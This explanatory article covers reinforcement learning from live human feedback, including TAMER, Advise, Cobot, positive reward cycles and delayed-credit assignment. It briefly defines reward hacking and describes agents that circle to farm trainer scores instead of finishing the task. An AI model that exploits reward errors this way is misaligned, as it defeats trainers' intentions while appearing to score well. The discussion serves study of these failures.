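# Learning a reward from a person who scores an agent while it is still training

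## How an agent learns from a person who watches it train

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, usually computed by a rule that a programmer writes, such as a point for each coin in a video game or a penalty each time a robot falls over. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. People can tell good scrambling from bad, but it is hard to turn that judgement into a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and with a rough formula the robot can score well while scrambling the egg badly.

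One way round this is to have a person, the trainer, watch the agent and judge its behaviour. The trainer can give a score (a number or a good/bad signal for behaviour just seen) or a comparison (a judgement of which of two short clips of behaviour is better). A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and the agent learns from the predictions. This is harder when the agent and the reward model learn at the same time, because the agent keeps changing while the trainer is still judging it and the reward model is still learning what the trainer likes.

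### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it observes a state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one or, when its battery is low, return to its base and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

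The agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a can the robot will collect ten steps from now counts 0.39 times as much as one it will collect on the next step. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

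A value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. The textbook leaves the robot's numbers open, so suppose that a search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1, that a search on a high battery drains it to low half the time, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Take the policy "search when high, recharge when low". The two values then satisfy

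$$v(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\,[0.5\,v(\text{high}) + 0.5\,v(\text{low})], \qquad v(\text{low}) = 0 + 0.9\,v(\text{high}),$$

which gives about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. Now let the robot, on a low battery, wait for one step before it goes back to this policy. It gains a can immediately, which recharging never brings, yet its expected return is 1 + 0.9 × 12.4, or about 12.2. Recharging is slightly better in the long run and worse on the next step. Anyone who scores the robot for recharging therefore has to decide which of the two to score, and the robot's program has to assume one or the other.

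Values depend on the agent's policy, so they may change when the policy changes, even under the same reward rule. The reward rule normally stays fixed. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent because it defines the task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". That separation weakens when the reward comes from a person watching the agent train, because the agent's behavior determines what the trainer sees and therefore what the reward model learns.

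### Why a model stands in for the trainer

The simplest scheme is to use the trainer's scores directly as the agent's rewards, but this takes a lot of the trainer's time. Large reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" at that scale. A thousand hours of play at normal speed would occupy a trainer for 25 forty-hour weeks. They instead trained a reward model to supply the rewards, and needed human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

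*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes other advantages of the split. Engineers can fit the reward model with ordinary supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and can test it in isolation. The agent can also practise on behaviour that nobody has judged. The drawback is that the agent now maximises a predicted reward, which may be wrong for behaviour the trainer has not seen. In reward hacking, the agent exploits such an error, raising the predicted reward through behaviour that the trainer would reject.

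With scores, fitting the model can be plain regression, in which the model learns to output the number the trainer gave. Comparisons need one more step, because the trainer never states a number. The usual method assumes that each clip has a hidden total reward, $R_1$ or $R_2$, and that the trainer prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If the model gives the two clips total rewards of 3 and 2, it predicts that the trainer will choose the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time. If the totals are 5 and 2, it predicts 95%. Fitting adjusts the model so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the prediction. Comparisons therefore leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the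 predicted rewards to an average of zero before the agent used them.

### Three processes that run side by side

Christiano and colleagues describe a loop of three processes. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to raise the predicted reward. In the second, a program cuts clips from recordings of the agent, and the trainer judges them in pairs. The third refits the reward model to all the judgements collected so far and passes the model's updated parameters (its adjustable numbers) back to the agent.

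The processes run without waiting for one another, which Kaufmann and colleagues regard as the key to making the method practical, since the trainer can take a break without stopping the agent. They also describe a version in which the processes take turns. The program draws clips from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, shows them to the trainer, and refits the reward model on the answers. The agent then gathers new experience and updates its policy, and the cycle repeats.

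When the trainer and the agent work in parallel, the feedback lags behind the policy. The contractors who served as trainers for Christiano and colleagues averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. Suppose that a trainer takes 4 seconds, that the reward model refits after every 100 answers, and that the policy updates 100 times a minute. The policy then updates about 670 times between refits, guided each time by judgements of what earlier policies did. Whether this does any harm depends on how much the agent's behaviour changes over those 670 updates.

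### Four ways to collect the judgements

Projects differ in when the trainer judges and in how often the reward model changes as a result.

| Arrangement | When the trainer judges | The reward model while the agent trains | Online? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live scoring | In real time, as the agent acts | Refits continually, if there is one | Yes |
| Occasional queries | Now and then, on recorded clips | Refits as answers come in | Yes |
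| Rounds | In batches, between stretches of training | Frozen within a stretch, refits between them | Yes |
| Once beforehand | Before training starts | Frozen throughout | No |

In live scoring, the trainer reacts to each decision as it happens. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, distinguish this feedback from preferences, where the trainer watches two behaviours and picks one. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people who had each scored agents in three visual games. Each person scored on a sliding scale from −1 to 1, for five minutes in one game and ten in each of the others. Ten scores span five seconds, so a ten-minute session yields about 1,200. The agent learned from these scores together with the game's own sparse reward, and once the person left, a reward model supplied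 the scores.

Occasional queries require far less of the person. In the online experiments of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), the agent trains on a reward model that is refitted to new feedback until a fixed budget of judgements runs out. Counting judgements makes comparisons look slightly better than they should, because the person has to watch two stretches of behaviour for each comparison but only one for each rating.

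Work on language models often proceeds in rounds. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a typical cycle in which, every few hundred training steps, the latest version of the language model writes answers, a grader marks them, and the reward model learns from the marks before training resumes. The grader there is an expert AI model rather than a person. As rounds get smaller, they become more like individual queries. In one scheme that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses, a round consists of a single observation.

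The last arrangement collects all the human preferences before optimising the agent. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the basic recipe for language models in three steps: train a model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this "offline" when no more preferences are collected after the initial set. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the weak point of the offline approach is coverage. If training leads the model to write in ways that the original data did not contain, there are no human judgements to correct the reward model there.

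Feedback is online if it keeps arriving during training and concerns what the agent does at that stage. It need not be immediate: a trainer who spends the evening judging clips from the afternoon's policy still gives online feedback. Usage varies, and the same method can be called either online or offline. Ji and Chen class comparisons of recorded clips as offline even when the agent's training depends on repeated batches of them, and reserve "online" for agents that have to adapt immediately. Research on language models usually uses the first, broader definition.

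### What moves, and what is scarce

An ordinary agent changes during training while its task stays the same. When a trainer scores the agent as it learns, the trainer's standard, the state distribution (how often the agent visits each state) and the learned reward all change together.

In Ji and Chen's example of a search task, a trainer may reward an agent for exploring early on, but penalize the same wandering later, when the trainer expects it to head for the target. A reward model that gives all these scores equal weight learns a standard somewhere in between, which the trainer never held. The improved agent also spends its time in places it seldom reached when the trainer gave the early scores, so the model's predictions there are guesses. New scores improve these guesses, but they also change the reward for actions the agent has already learned about, so the values it worked out under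 the old reward no longer hold. Because the reward model updates alongside the agent, the agent trains in a changing environment, which Kaufmann and colleagues list as a difficulty specific to learning from human feedback.

Freezing the reward model would stop one of these movements but make another worse, because the agent would keep drifting away from the behaviour the model was trained on. Most methods in this field trade one problem off against the other.

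Two constraints limit what a designer can do. The first is delay. A person needs time to see what happened and react, and by then a fast agent has acted again, perhaps several times. The program must then work out which past action the score was about, a problem called credit assignment. Queries mostly avoid this because the trainer judges a specific clip, though the trainer still does not say which moment of the clip determined the judgement. The second constraint is the trainer's time. Ji and Chen call continuous supervision "costly, time-consuming, and ultimately unsustainable". Slowing the agent down gives the trainer more time to respond, but it also means the trainer spends longer on each step of experience.

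### From Cobot to language models

Several of these difficulties appeared in an early trial with real users. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, placed a software character named Cobot in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and let any user reward or punish it from May to October 2000. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other or keeping quiet. It handled delayed feedback crudely, crediting whatever came in before its next action to the latest one. Over 63,123 actions it received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions, and 218 of those users gave twenty or fewer. For one user, who gave 594, Cobot learned to start a "roll call", a local word game, with probability 0.99, which closely matched that user's rewards. Yet Cobot's average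 reward fell over the five months, so this standard measure of progress in reinforcement learning was close to useless here. Isbell and colleagues attributed the fall to users' tastes changing as the novelty wore off, and to users no longer bothering to reward Cobot once it behaved as they liked.

Cobot fed its users' rewards directly into a learning algorithm, as did the simulated robot that Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave to volunteers in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. The volunteers used the reward signal to steer what the robot would do next as well as to judge what it had just done. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot to accept such guidance, it learned better. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, extended this work with an explicit model of the trainer's scores, so that the agent could continue without the trainer. They cite as related work the "clicker training"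 of robotic and simulated dogs, named after the clicking device that animal trainers use as a reward. Later researchers extended TAMER to deep neural networks and, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, argued that human feedback differs from an ordinary reward. Learning from comparisons began separately in 2011, when two groups independently proposed it. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Others then applied it to language models, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. It is now, according to Lambert, one component of post-training, the set of methods that turn a raw language model into a usable one.

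## What a score tells the agent

When a trainer presses a "good" button, the agent's program receives a number, say +1. The designer has to decide what that number measures, because the agent can behave very differently depending on how its program uses the number.

Suppose a robot has just driven forward at a junction where it could also have turned, and the trainer presses the button once. The robot can treat the score as a reward to add up over time, like a coin in a video game. The press then raises the value of driving forward at the junction and of every earlier move that leads there, so the robot has an incentive to return and collect the score again. Cobot learned this way, as did Thomaz and Breazeal's simulated robot.

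The designer can instead treat the score as a complete judgment of the action, as TAMER does. This assumes that the trainer has already considered what the action leads to, so the program only has to predict the score for each available action and choose the action with the highest one. The robot will drive forward the next time it reaches the junction, but the score won't lead it to go back there. Zhang and colleagues describe a TAMER score as roughly the value of the action for an agent that then behaves exactly as the trainer wants.

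The score can also serve as evidence about which action is correct. This is the idea behind Advise, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013. For each action in each state, Advise counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones. If the difference is $\Delta$, and the trainer labels an action correctly with probability $C$, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

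With $C = 0.8$, one press of "right" makes it 80% likely that driving forward is correct, two presses 94% and three 98%. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out. After a few presses, more praise barely changes the probability, so repeated praise does not build up an ever-larger reward for the robot to return to.

Advise multiplies this probability by the probability that the agent's own learning gives the action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the robot's own learning gives turning 0.7 and driving forward 0.3, one press for driving forward raises that option to 0.41. Praise for driving forward can never raise it above 0.46 on its own, because turning, which nobody has scored, keeps an even chance of being correct. If the trainer presses once for driving forward and also marks turning as wrong once, driving forward rises to 0.63. Zhang and colleagues class Advise with the methods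 that treat feedback as reward, but the formula never adds up the trainer's scores along a route, so it produces quite different behaviour from Cobot's.

A later method, COACH, treats the score as an advantage, meaning how much better the action was than the agent's average behaviour in that situation.

### Why adding up scores can keep an agent from its goal

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dog whose owner wants it to walk along a path into the house. She gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. The dog will learn the route if it takes the biscuits as a sign of what she wants, but if it tries to get as many biscuits as possible, it will walk back and forth along the path and never go in.

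Suppose that the door is three steps away, that each step towards it scores 1 and each step back scores 0, and that the exercise ends at the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two plans earn

$$\text{finishing: } 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, \qquad \text{pacing: } 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} = 5.26.$$

Pacing right in front of the door is even better, at 5.74. But an agent that looks only at the next score compares 1 with 0 at every step and walks straight in.

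The discount factor $\gamma$ doesn't have to be very high for the agent to earn more by delaying the finish. One step from the door, finishing earns 1. Stepping back and then taking two steps forward earns $0 + \gamma + \gamma^2$, which is more than 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. A bigger score for the last step would help, but it would have to be almost 5 times an ordinary score when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 50 times when $\gamma$ is 0.99, and without discounting no finite score would be big enough.

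The owner could also punish each step back as much as she rewards each step forward. Pacing would then earn only 0.53, and the dog would go in. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* restates a classical result close to this. If each state has a fixed number, and the extra reward for a step is the new state's discounted number minus the old state's number, the best policy doesn't change. Without discounting, these extra rewards add up to zero around any loop. Whether this helps in practice depends on whether people score this way.

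### How often people reward going in circles

A positive reward cycle is a sequence of moves that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward. Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to score 24 separate moves by virtual dogs on a small grid, using a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave scores that created at least one positive reward cycle. When a loop mixed praise and scolding, the researchers judged whether it gave a net gain by what that participant had said a dog would find worthwhile. About two fifths of the participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. A similar number rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

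The problem also appeared when people worked with a single animal. In a follow-up, 37 people trained one dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of the feedback. On the last day it walked a six-step loop through the garden, and its trainers' scores for the loop still came to +0.67 on average, on a scale where the best possible score for one move is 1. When another group first saw seven days of perfect behaviour, the average fell to 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but they still praised the correct steps along the way. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate which actions are right, and do not design them to be maximised.

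An agent that maximises a person's scores can still fail completely at the task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone took reward models from 19 people who had trained an agent on mountain car, a standard test in which a simulated car must rock between two hills to reach the top of one. They froze the models and had a new agent learn from each at different discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, the agents performed as badly as possible under all 19 models, and at 0.99 they did so under 18. The failing agents collected more predicted reward than the successful ones. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents and saw each going round in circles.

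Those 19 people had trained an agent that looked only at the next score, and they might have scored a more far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people each trained an agent live in a small maze, with a discount factor assigned at random. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Each group had only seven to ten people, but the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained a loop with a net gain in reward. Some trainers tried to adapt. One, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the reward key had little effect and that only punishment worked.

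Summing scores can work if the agent keeps receiving them after it reaches the goal. If the dog returned to the start of the path as soon as it went through the door, walking the route repeatedly would earn 1 on every step, or 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, against 5.74 for pacing. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) made this change to the maze, and agents then did well at every discount factor below 1. The paper describes its agent with a factor of 0.99 as the first to learn successfully from human scores while giving substantial weight to scores far in the future.

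An agent benefits from looking beyond the next score, because if it knows where the goal is, it can find another way when its usual route is blocked. An agent that looks only at the next score needs the trainer to "micromanage" its behaviour. But the maze had just 30 states, and the program recalculated the value of all of them about 40 times per move. When the agent mainly updated states near its current position, as agents in bigger tasks usually must, generous scoring caused problems again.

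### How TAMER works

TAMER avoids the loops by ignoring future scores. In the version Knox and Stone built for Tetris, each turn goes as follows.

1. The program describes the board with 22 numbers, or features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them).
2. For each legal placement of the falling piece, it works out how much each feature would change, $\Delta f_i$, and predicts the trainer's score as a weighted sum, $\hat h = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta f_i$.
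3. It makes the placement with the highest predicted score, choosing at random between ties.
4. The trainer watches and may respond with a score $h$.
5. If $h$ isn't zero, the program corrects every weight: $w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(h - \hat h)\,\Delta f_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a placement adds two holes and raises the tallest column by one, and the current weights on these features are −0.1 and −0.2. The predicted score is −0.4. The trainer gives −1, so the prediction was 0.6 too high. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights become −0.22 and −0.26, and the program would now predict −0.70 for the same placement. It would also predict lower scores than before for other placements that make holes, including ones the trainer has never seen.

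The program calculates what the board would look like after each placement, but only to predict the score for that placement. It doesn't add the scores it might receive later. This makes learning much simpler, because only the supervised learning remains. But the trainer has to think ahead, for example by punishing a placement that looks tidy now but will cause trouble three pieces later.

Nine people trained the Tetris agent, four of them with no background in computer science. Knox and Stone compared its results with published results for agents that learned from the game itself.

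| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was by far the quickest to become a passable player, though one rejected version of the relational agent had reached about 42 lines by its third game before forgetting what it had learned. The best autonomous agents eventually cleared thousands of times more lines than TAMER. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent couldn't get any better.

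Knox and Stone suspected that the learning rule held TAMER back more than the trainers did. Some of the stronger agents used the same kind of weighted sum, but other methods that correct the weights a little at a time, as TAMER does, had also done badly at Tetris. A trainer's own skill doesn't have to limit the agent either. Zhang and colleagues report that people using a later version of TAMER, based on deep neural networks, trained agents that played better than the trainers themselves.

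TAMER suits a task where mistakes during training have serious consequences and a decent result soon is more useful than an excellent one after 3,000 attempts. Training a physical robot that wears out with use is one example.

### What silence means

Trainers don't react to every action, so a program needs a way to handle unscored steps. The Tetris version of TAMER skipped them, because the trainer might have been letting the agent carry on with what it had learned. In their later maze experiments, Knox and Stone started every step with a score of 0 and updated the model whether or not the trainer reacted.

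How the program treats silence can change what the agent does. Suppose a trainer praises a good move four times and then, satisfied, stays silent the next ten times the agent makes it. If the program ignores silence, the move's average score stays at 1. If it records each silence as a 0, the average drops to 0.29. The agent will then switch to any alternative with a higher average, perhaps a worse move that the trainer praised once early on. Real trainers can fall silent in this way, as Cobot's users did when they stopped rewarding it once it behaved as they liked.

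If scores are read as evidence, silence can be informative, but its meaning depends on the trainer. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Loftin and colleagues, who found that some people mostly reward correct actions and ignore the rest, while others mostly punish wrong ones and some hardly respond at all. Experience training pets was one factor that affected a person's style. If a trainer is silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, and the two kinds of action are equally common, the probability that an action met with silence was correct is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. For a trainer who is silent after 90% of correct actions and 20% of wrong ones, it is 82%.

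Instructions can settle in advance what a trainer's silence means. Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that the agent would take their silence as approval and others that it would take it as criticism. The trainers used silence as they had been instructed, and the agent did well only when it interpreted silence the same way. Telling people what silence will mean takes very little effort and seems safer than guessing afterwards.

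### Trainers who score too kindly

People who train agents live tend to reward them more than they punish them. Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or mountain car. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, but their trainers had still praised them more than they punished them. In Thomaz and Breazeal's study, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the robot was performing worst.

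People's bias toward positive scores might be stronger when the robot is likeable. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, in half of which it failed. Participants gave 1.71 positive scores for each negative one when the robot's screen showed a plain face, and 2.65 when it showed a cute one. The difference could be chance (p = 0.061), but both ratios are high for a robot that failed half the time.

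Trainers don't always give mostly positive scores. In the maze, everyone who trained an agent with a discount factor of 0 did, but most of those who used a factor of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative scores, probably because praise was making their agents go in circles. The people who scored isolated moves for Ho and colleagues averaged −0.03, almost exactly neutral, but nearly all of them still created cycles, since scores can balance overall and still reward a particular loop.

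How much harm generous scoring does depends on how the agent interprets the scores. In the earlier example, the dog gets +1 for a step forward and −1 for a step back. If the trainer adds 0.5 to every score, finishing earns 4.07 and pacing earns 5.53, so an agent that sums its scores will pace rather than enter the house. TAMER's choice doesn't change, because adding the same amount to every action's score leaves their order the same. Generous scoring harms TAMER only when trainers are more generous to some actions than to others.

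Advise can also become nearly certain that a wrong action is correct. If a trainer praises a wrong action 12 times out of 20 and criticizes it the other 8, the difference is 4, and with $C$ set to 0.8 the formula gives a 99.6% probability that the action is correct.

Eggers and colleagues randomly turned some praise into criticism when a person seemed too generous, which their program detected by comparing the person's scores with the task's true reward. The method is useful for experiments, but a designer who already had the true reward wouldn't need a person to train the agent.

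### Scores or comparisons

Asking which of two clips is better avoids some of these problems, since a trainer who is equally lenient with both will still pick the same one. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model (1952), whose formula is in the previous section. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) presents it alongside the corresponding method for scores. In both methods, the reward model predicts a reward for every step, and a clip's total $R$ is the sum over its steps. Training reduces the squared error $(y - R)^2$ for a score $y$, and $-\log P(1 \succ 2)$ for a comparison in which the trainer prefers clip 1. A tie counts as half a win for each clip.

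Comparisons should be more consistent than scores, because only the difference between the two clips matters and the trainer doesn't have to keep using a scale in the same way. A trainer might give good clips 0.8 and poor ones 0.4 in the morning, then become stricter and give them 0.4 and 0 in the afternoon. If most of the poor clips came up in the morning and most of the good ones in the afternoon, the scores would make the two kinds look nearly equal. If the trainer had compared a good clip with a poor one instead, they would have preferred the good one at either time of day. Comparisons protect against a shift that affects both clips alike, but not against a change in what the trainer considers good.

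That argument is about arithmetic and doesn't show how consistent people are. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from comparisons, dated 2012 to 2024, and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. They concentrated on comparisons because comparisons can take less of a person's time than scores.

Each comparison also gives less information than a score. Ten scores are enough to rank ten clips, but ranking them by comparisons alone may take at least 22 comparisons. Ten clips have about 3.6 million possible orders, and each answer can at best halve the number that remain.

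Comparisons are awkward for someone watching an agent live, since there is only one behaviour to watch. While the trainer studies two recorded clips, each typically a second or two long, the agent has to wait or carry on unobserved. A live score can also apply to a recent action, even if the program has to work out which one. A comparison covers both clips in full, so if each contains 20 steps, one answer has to inform the predicted rewards for all 40 steps.

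Comparisons don't get rid of loops either. Suppose that a trainer's choices fit a reward of +1 for each step towards the door and −1 for each step back. They fit +2 and 0 equally well, since comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point. An agent that sums rewards at a discount factor of 0.9 goes through the door if the rewards are +1 and −1. If they are +2 and 0, an agent three steps from the door gets 5.42 for finishing and 10.5 for pacing back and forth. Whether the agent goes through the door therefore depends on where the designer sets the zero point.

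## Matching a late score to the behaviour it was about

Live scores arrive late and don't identify the behaviour they are about. If a trainer watching a robot drive around a room presses "bad" a second after it takes a wrong turn, the robot has already made other moves, and the program has to estimate which one the trainer meant. This problem doesn't arise when a trainer judges recorded clips, because each score is linked to a clip even if the trainer answers late.

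### Late judgements with a known target

People can be slow to judge finished material. In the human evaluation for *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), each judgement took an average of 73 seconds for Reddit material and 51 seconds for chats, including reading time. An agent that acts twice a second would take about 146 actions in 73 seconds. But each judgement in the evaluation was about the text on the screen, so nobody had to work out what it referred to.

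Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, proved a limit on how much this kind of delay can cost. Their agent goes through $K$ episodes (attempts at a task) of $H$ steps each and receives a loss, the opposite of a reward, for every step. It sees its own moves immediately, but the losses for an episode may arrive many episodes later, labelled with the episode they belong to. Adding up the delays of all the episodes gives the total delay $D$. The agent's regret is the extra loss it suffers over the whole of training compared with the best single policy. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $K$ or $D$, the regret is at most

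$$H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK} + H^3\sqrt{D}.$$

The first term would be there even if every loss arrived on time, and the delay adds the second. If every loss is 100 episodes late, the total delay $D$ over 10,000 episodes is 1 million. Its square root is 1,000, or 0.1 per episode. Over 1 million episodes, $D$ is 100 million and its square root is 10,000, or 0.01 per episode. The delay matters less as training goes on, even though each loss is still 100 episodes late. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can avoid a term that grows with $\sqrt{D}$.

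The square root comes from a trade-off in how fast the agent learns. Let $\eta$ be roughly how much the policy changes in each episode, and let $D$ be the total delay. Ignoring constants and factors of $H$, the agent loses about $1/\eta$ in reward by learning slowly and about $\eta D$ by acting on old feedback, because each episode of waiting moves the policy further from the one that earned the feedback. With $D = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\eta = 0.01$ gives a loss of 100 + 10,000, and $\eta = 0.0001$ gives 10,000 + 100. The best choice is $\eta = 1/\sqrt{D} = 0.001$, which gives 1,000 + 1,000. An agent that gets its feedback late should therefore change its policy less in each episode.

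Labelled delay does so little harm that Kulkarni and colleagues add some on purpose. Their algorithm keeps updating the current policy while it uses later episodes to evaluate an earlier one, which improved the best known guarantees even for tasks without delay. But the proof assumes that all losses are fixed before training starts, so it doesn't cover a trainer who becomes stricter as the agent improves. The method also needs labels, which live scores don't have.

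### Spreading one score over several actions

If a score has no label, the program can start from an assumption about how long trainers take to react. The assumption takes the form of a delay density $f_{\text{delay}}(t)$, which describes how likely each delay is. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, used it to calculate how much a score should count for each recent action. If an action starts at time $t^s$ and ends at $t^e$, and the score arrives at $t^f$, the weight is

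$$w = \int_{t^f - t^e}^{t^f - t^s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt.$$

The lower limit is the time since the action ended and the upper limit is the time since it began. The weight is therefore the probability that the trainer was reacting to something that happened during that action. Deep TAMER assumes that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds is equally likely, so the density is 1/3.8 in that range and zero outside it.

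Suppose each of the robot's actions lasts 0.5 seconds and a score arrives just as an action ends. For this latest action, only delays from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds count, so its weight is 0.3/3.8, or 0.079. Each of the seven actions before it gets 0.5/3.8, or 0.132, so the score is spread over eight actions. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used a narrower range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds when testing TAMER on a robot. With that range, the last two actions get a weight of 0.5 each and earlier actions get none.

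Deep TAMER uses the whole score as the target for each action instead of dividing it among them. It trains the reward model to reduce $w\,(\hat h - h)^2$, where $h$ is the score, $\hat h$ is the predicted score for the action, and $w$ is the action's weight. If the trainer gives −1 for one wrong turn, the model learns to predict −1 for all eight actions, but those with smaller weights affect it less.

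To see the effect of this blurring, suppose the eight actions were seven good moves forward and one wrong turn, which wasn't the latest action. The trainer gives −1. Later the robot makes eight moves forward and gets +1. If the model treats all moves forward alike, its prediction for them settles at the weighted average, (1 − 0.868)/1.868, or 0.07, when it should be +1. With the narrow range, and the turn among the last two actions, the prediction would be (1 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0.33. The model predicts −1 for the turn in both cases, so it still ranks the two actions correctly, but with the wide range it rates good driving barely above neutral.

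More scores can repair some of this damage, because the wrong turn is there every time the trainer gives −1 for it, while the actions around it vary. They help less if the same actions always occur close together. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, where they used Deep TAMER to train an agent to walk clockwise around a room in Minecraft. The agent could go forward, rotate left or rotate right. The researchers assumed delays of 0.2 to 2 seconds, so the periods covered by successive scores overlapped, and scores meant for one rotation also counted for the other. The agent ended up looping between the two. There were only three runs, two of the researchers were the trainers, and they were comparing Deep TAMER with their own method.

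A range that is too narrow causes a different error. If the trainer takes 1.5 seconds to react and the range stops at 0.8, the wrong turn gets a weight of zero and the program assigns the whole penalty to the two latest actions. The robot may have been steering back on course by then, in which case it is penalised for recovering. More scores from the same trainer won't fix this, because the trainer's delay will still fall outside the range.

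Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, ran into both problems in a related setting, where a person takes over the controls of a simulated car when it drives badly. They tested an existing method that learns to avoid whatever the car was doing just before a takeover, using windows of 5 and 30 steps. Treating all of the last 30 steps as bad worked poorly, probably because some of the driving in them was good. Treating everything outside the window as good also worked poorly. They settled on a compromise that labelled the steps outside the 30-step window as good and left the rest unlabelled. On a simulated highway, every drive still ended early in a failure such as a crash.

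### Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling

Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player moves a character up or down, releases the ball and can make it spin once as it rolls. The agent chose an action about 20 times a second, so each score covered about 76 actions, each with a weight of 0.013. The trainers gave a score about every 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, so a typical action was covered by three scores.

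The agent had to learn from the picture on the screen, and a 15-minute session produced only about 1,000 scores. Two techniques made this possible. First, before the trainer arrived, the researchers trained one neural network, the encoder, to compress two successive frames from 51,200 numbers to 100, and another to rebuild the frames from those 100 numbers. They used frames from random play, so this step needed no human judgement. They then froze the encoder, so the scores only had to train a small network on top of it. Second, the program kept a replay buffer of feedback. It learned from each new score when it arrived, stored the score with the actions in its range, and made another update from the stored scores every 10 steps.

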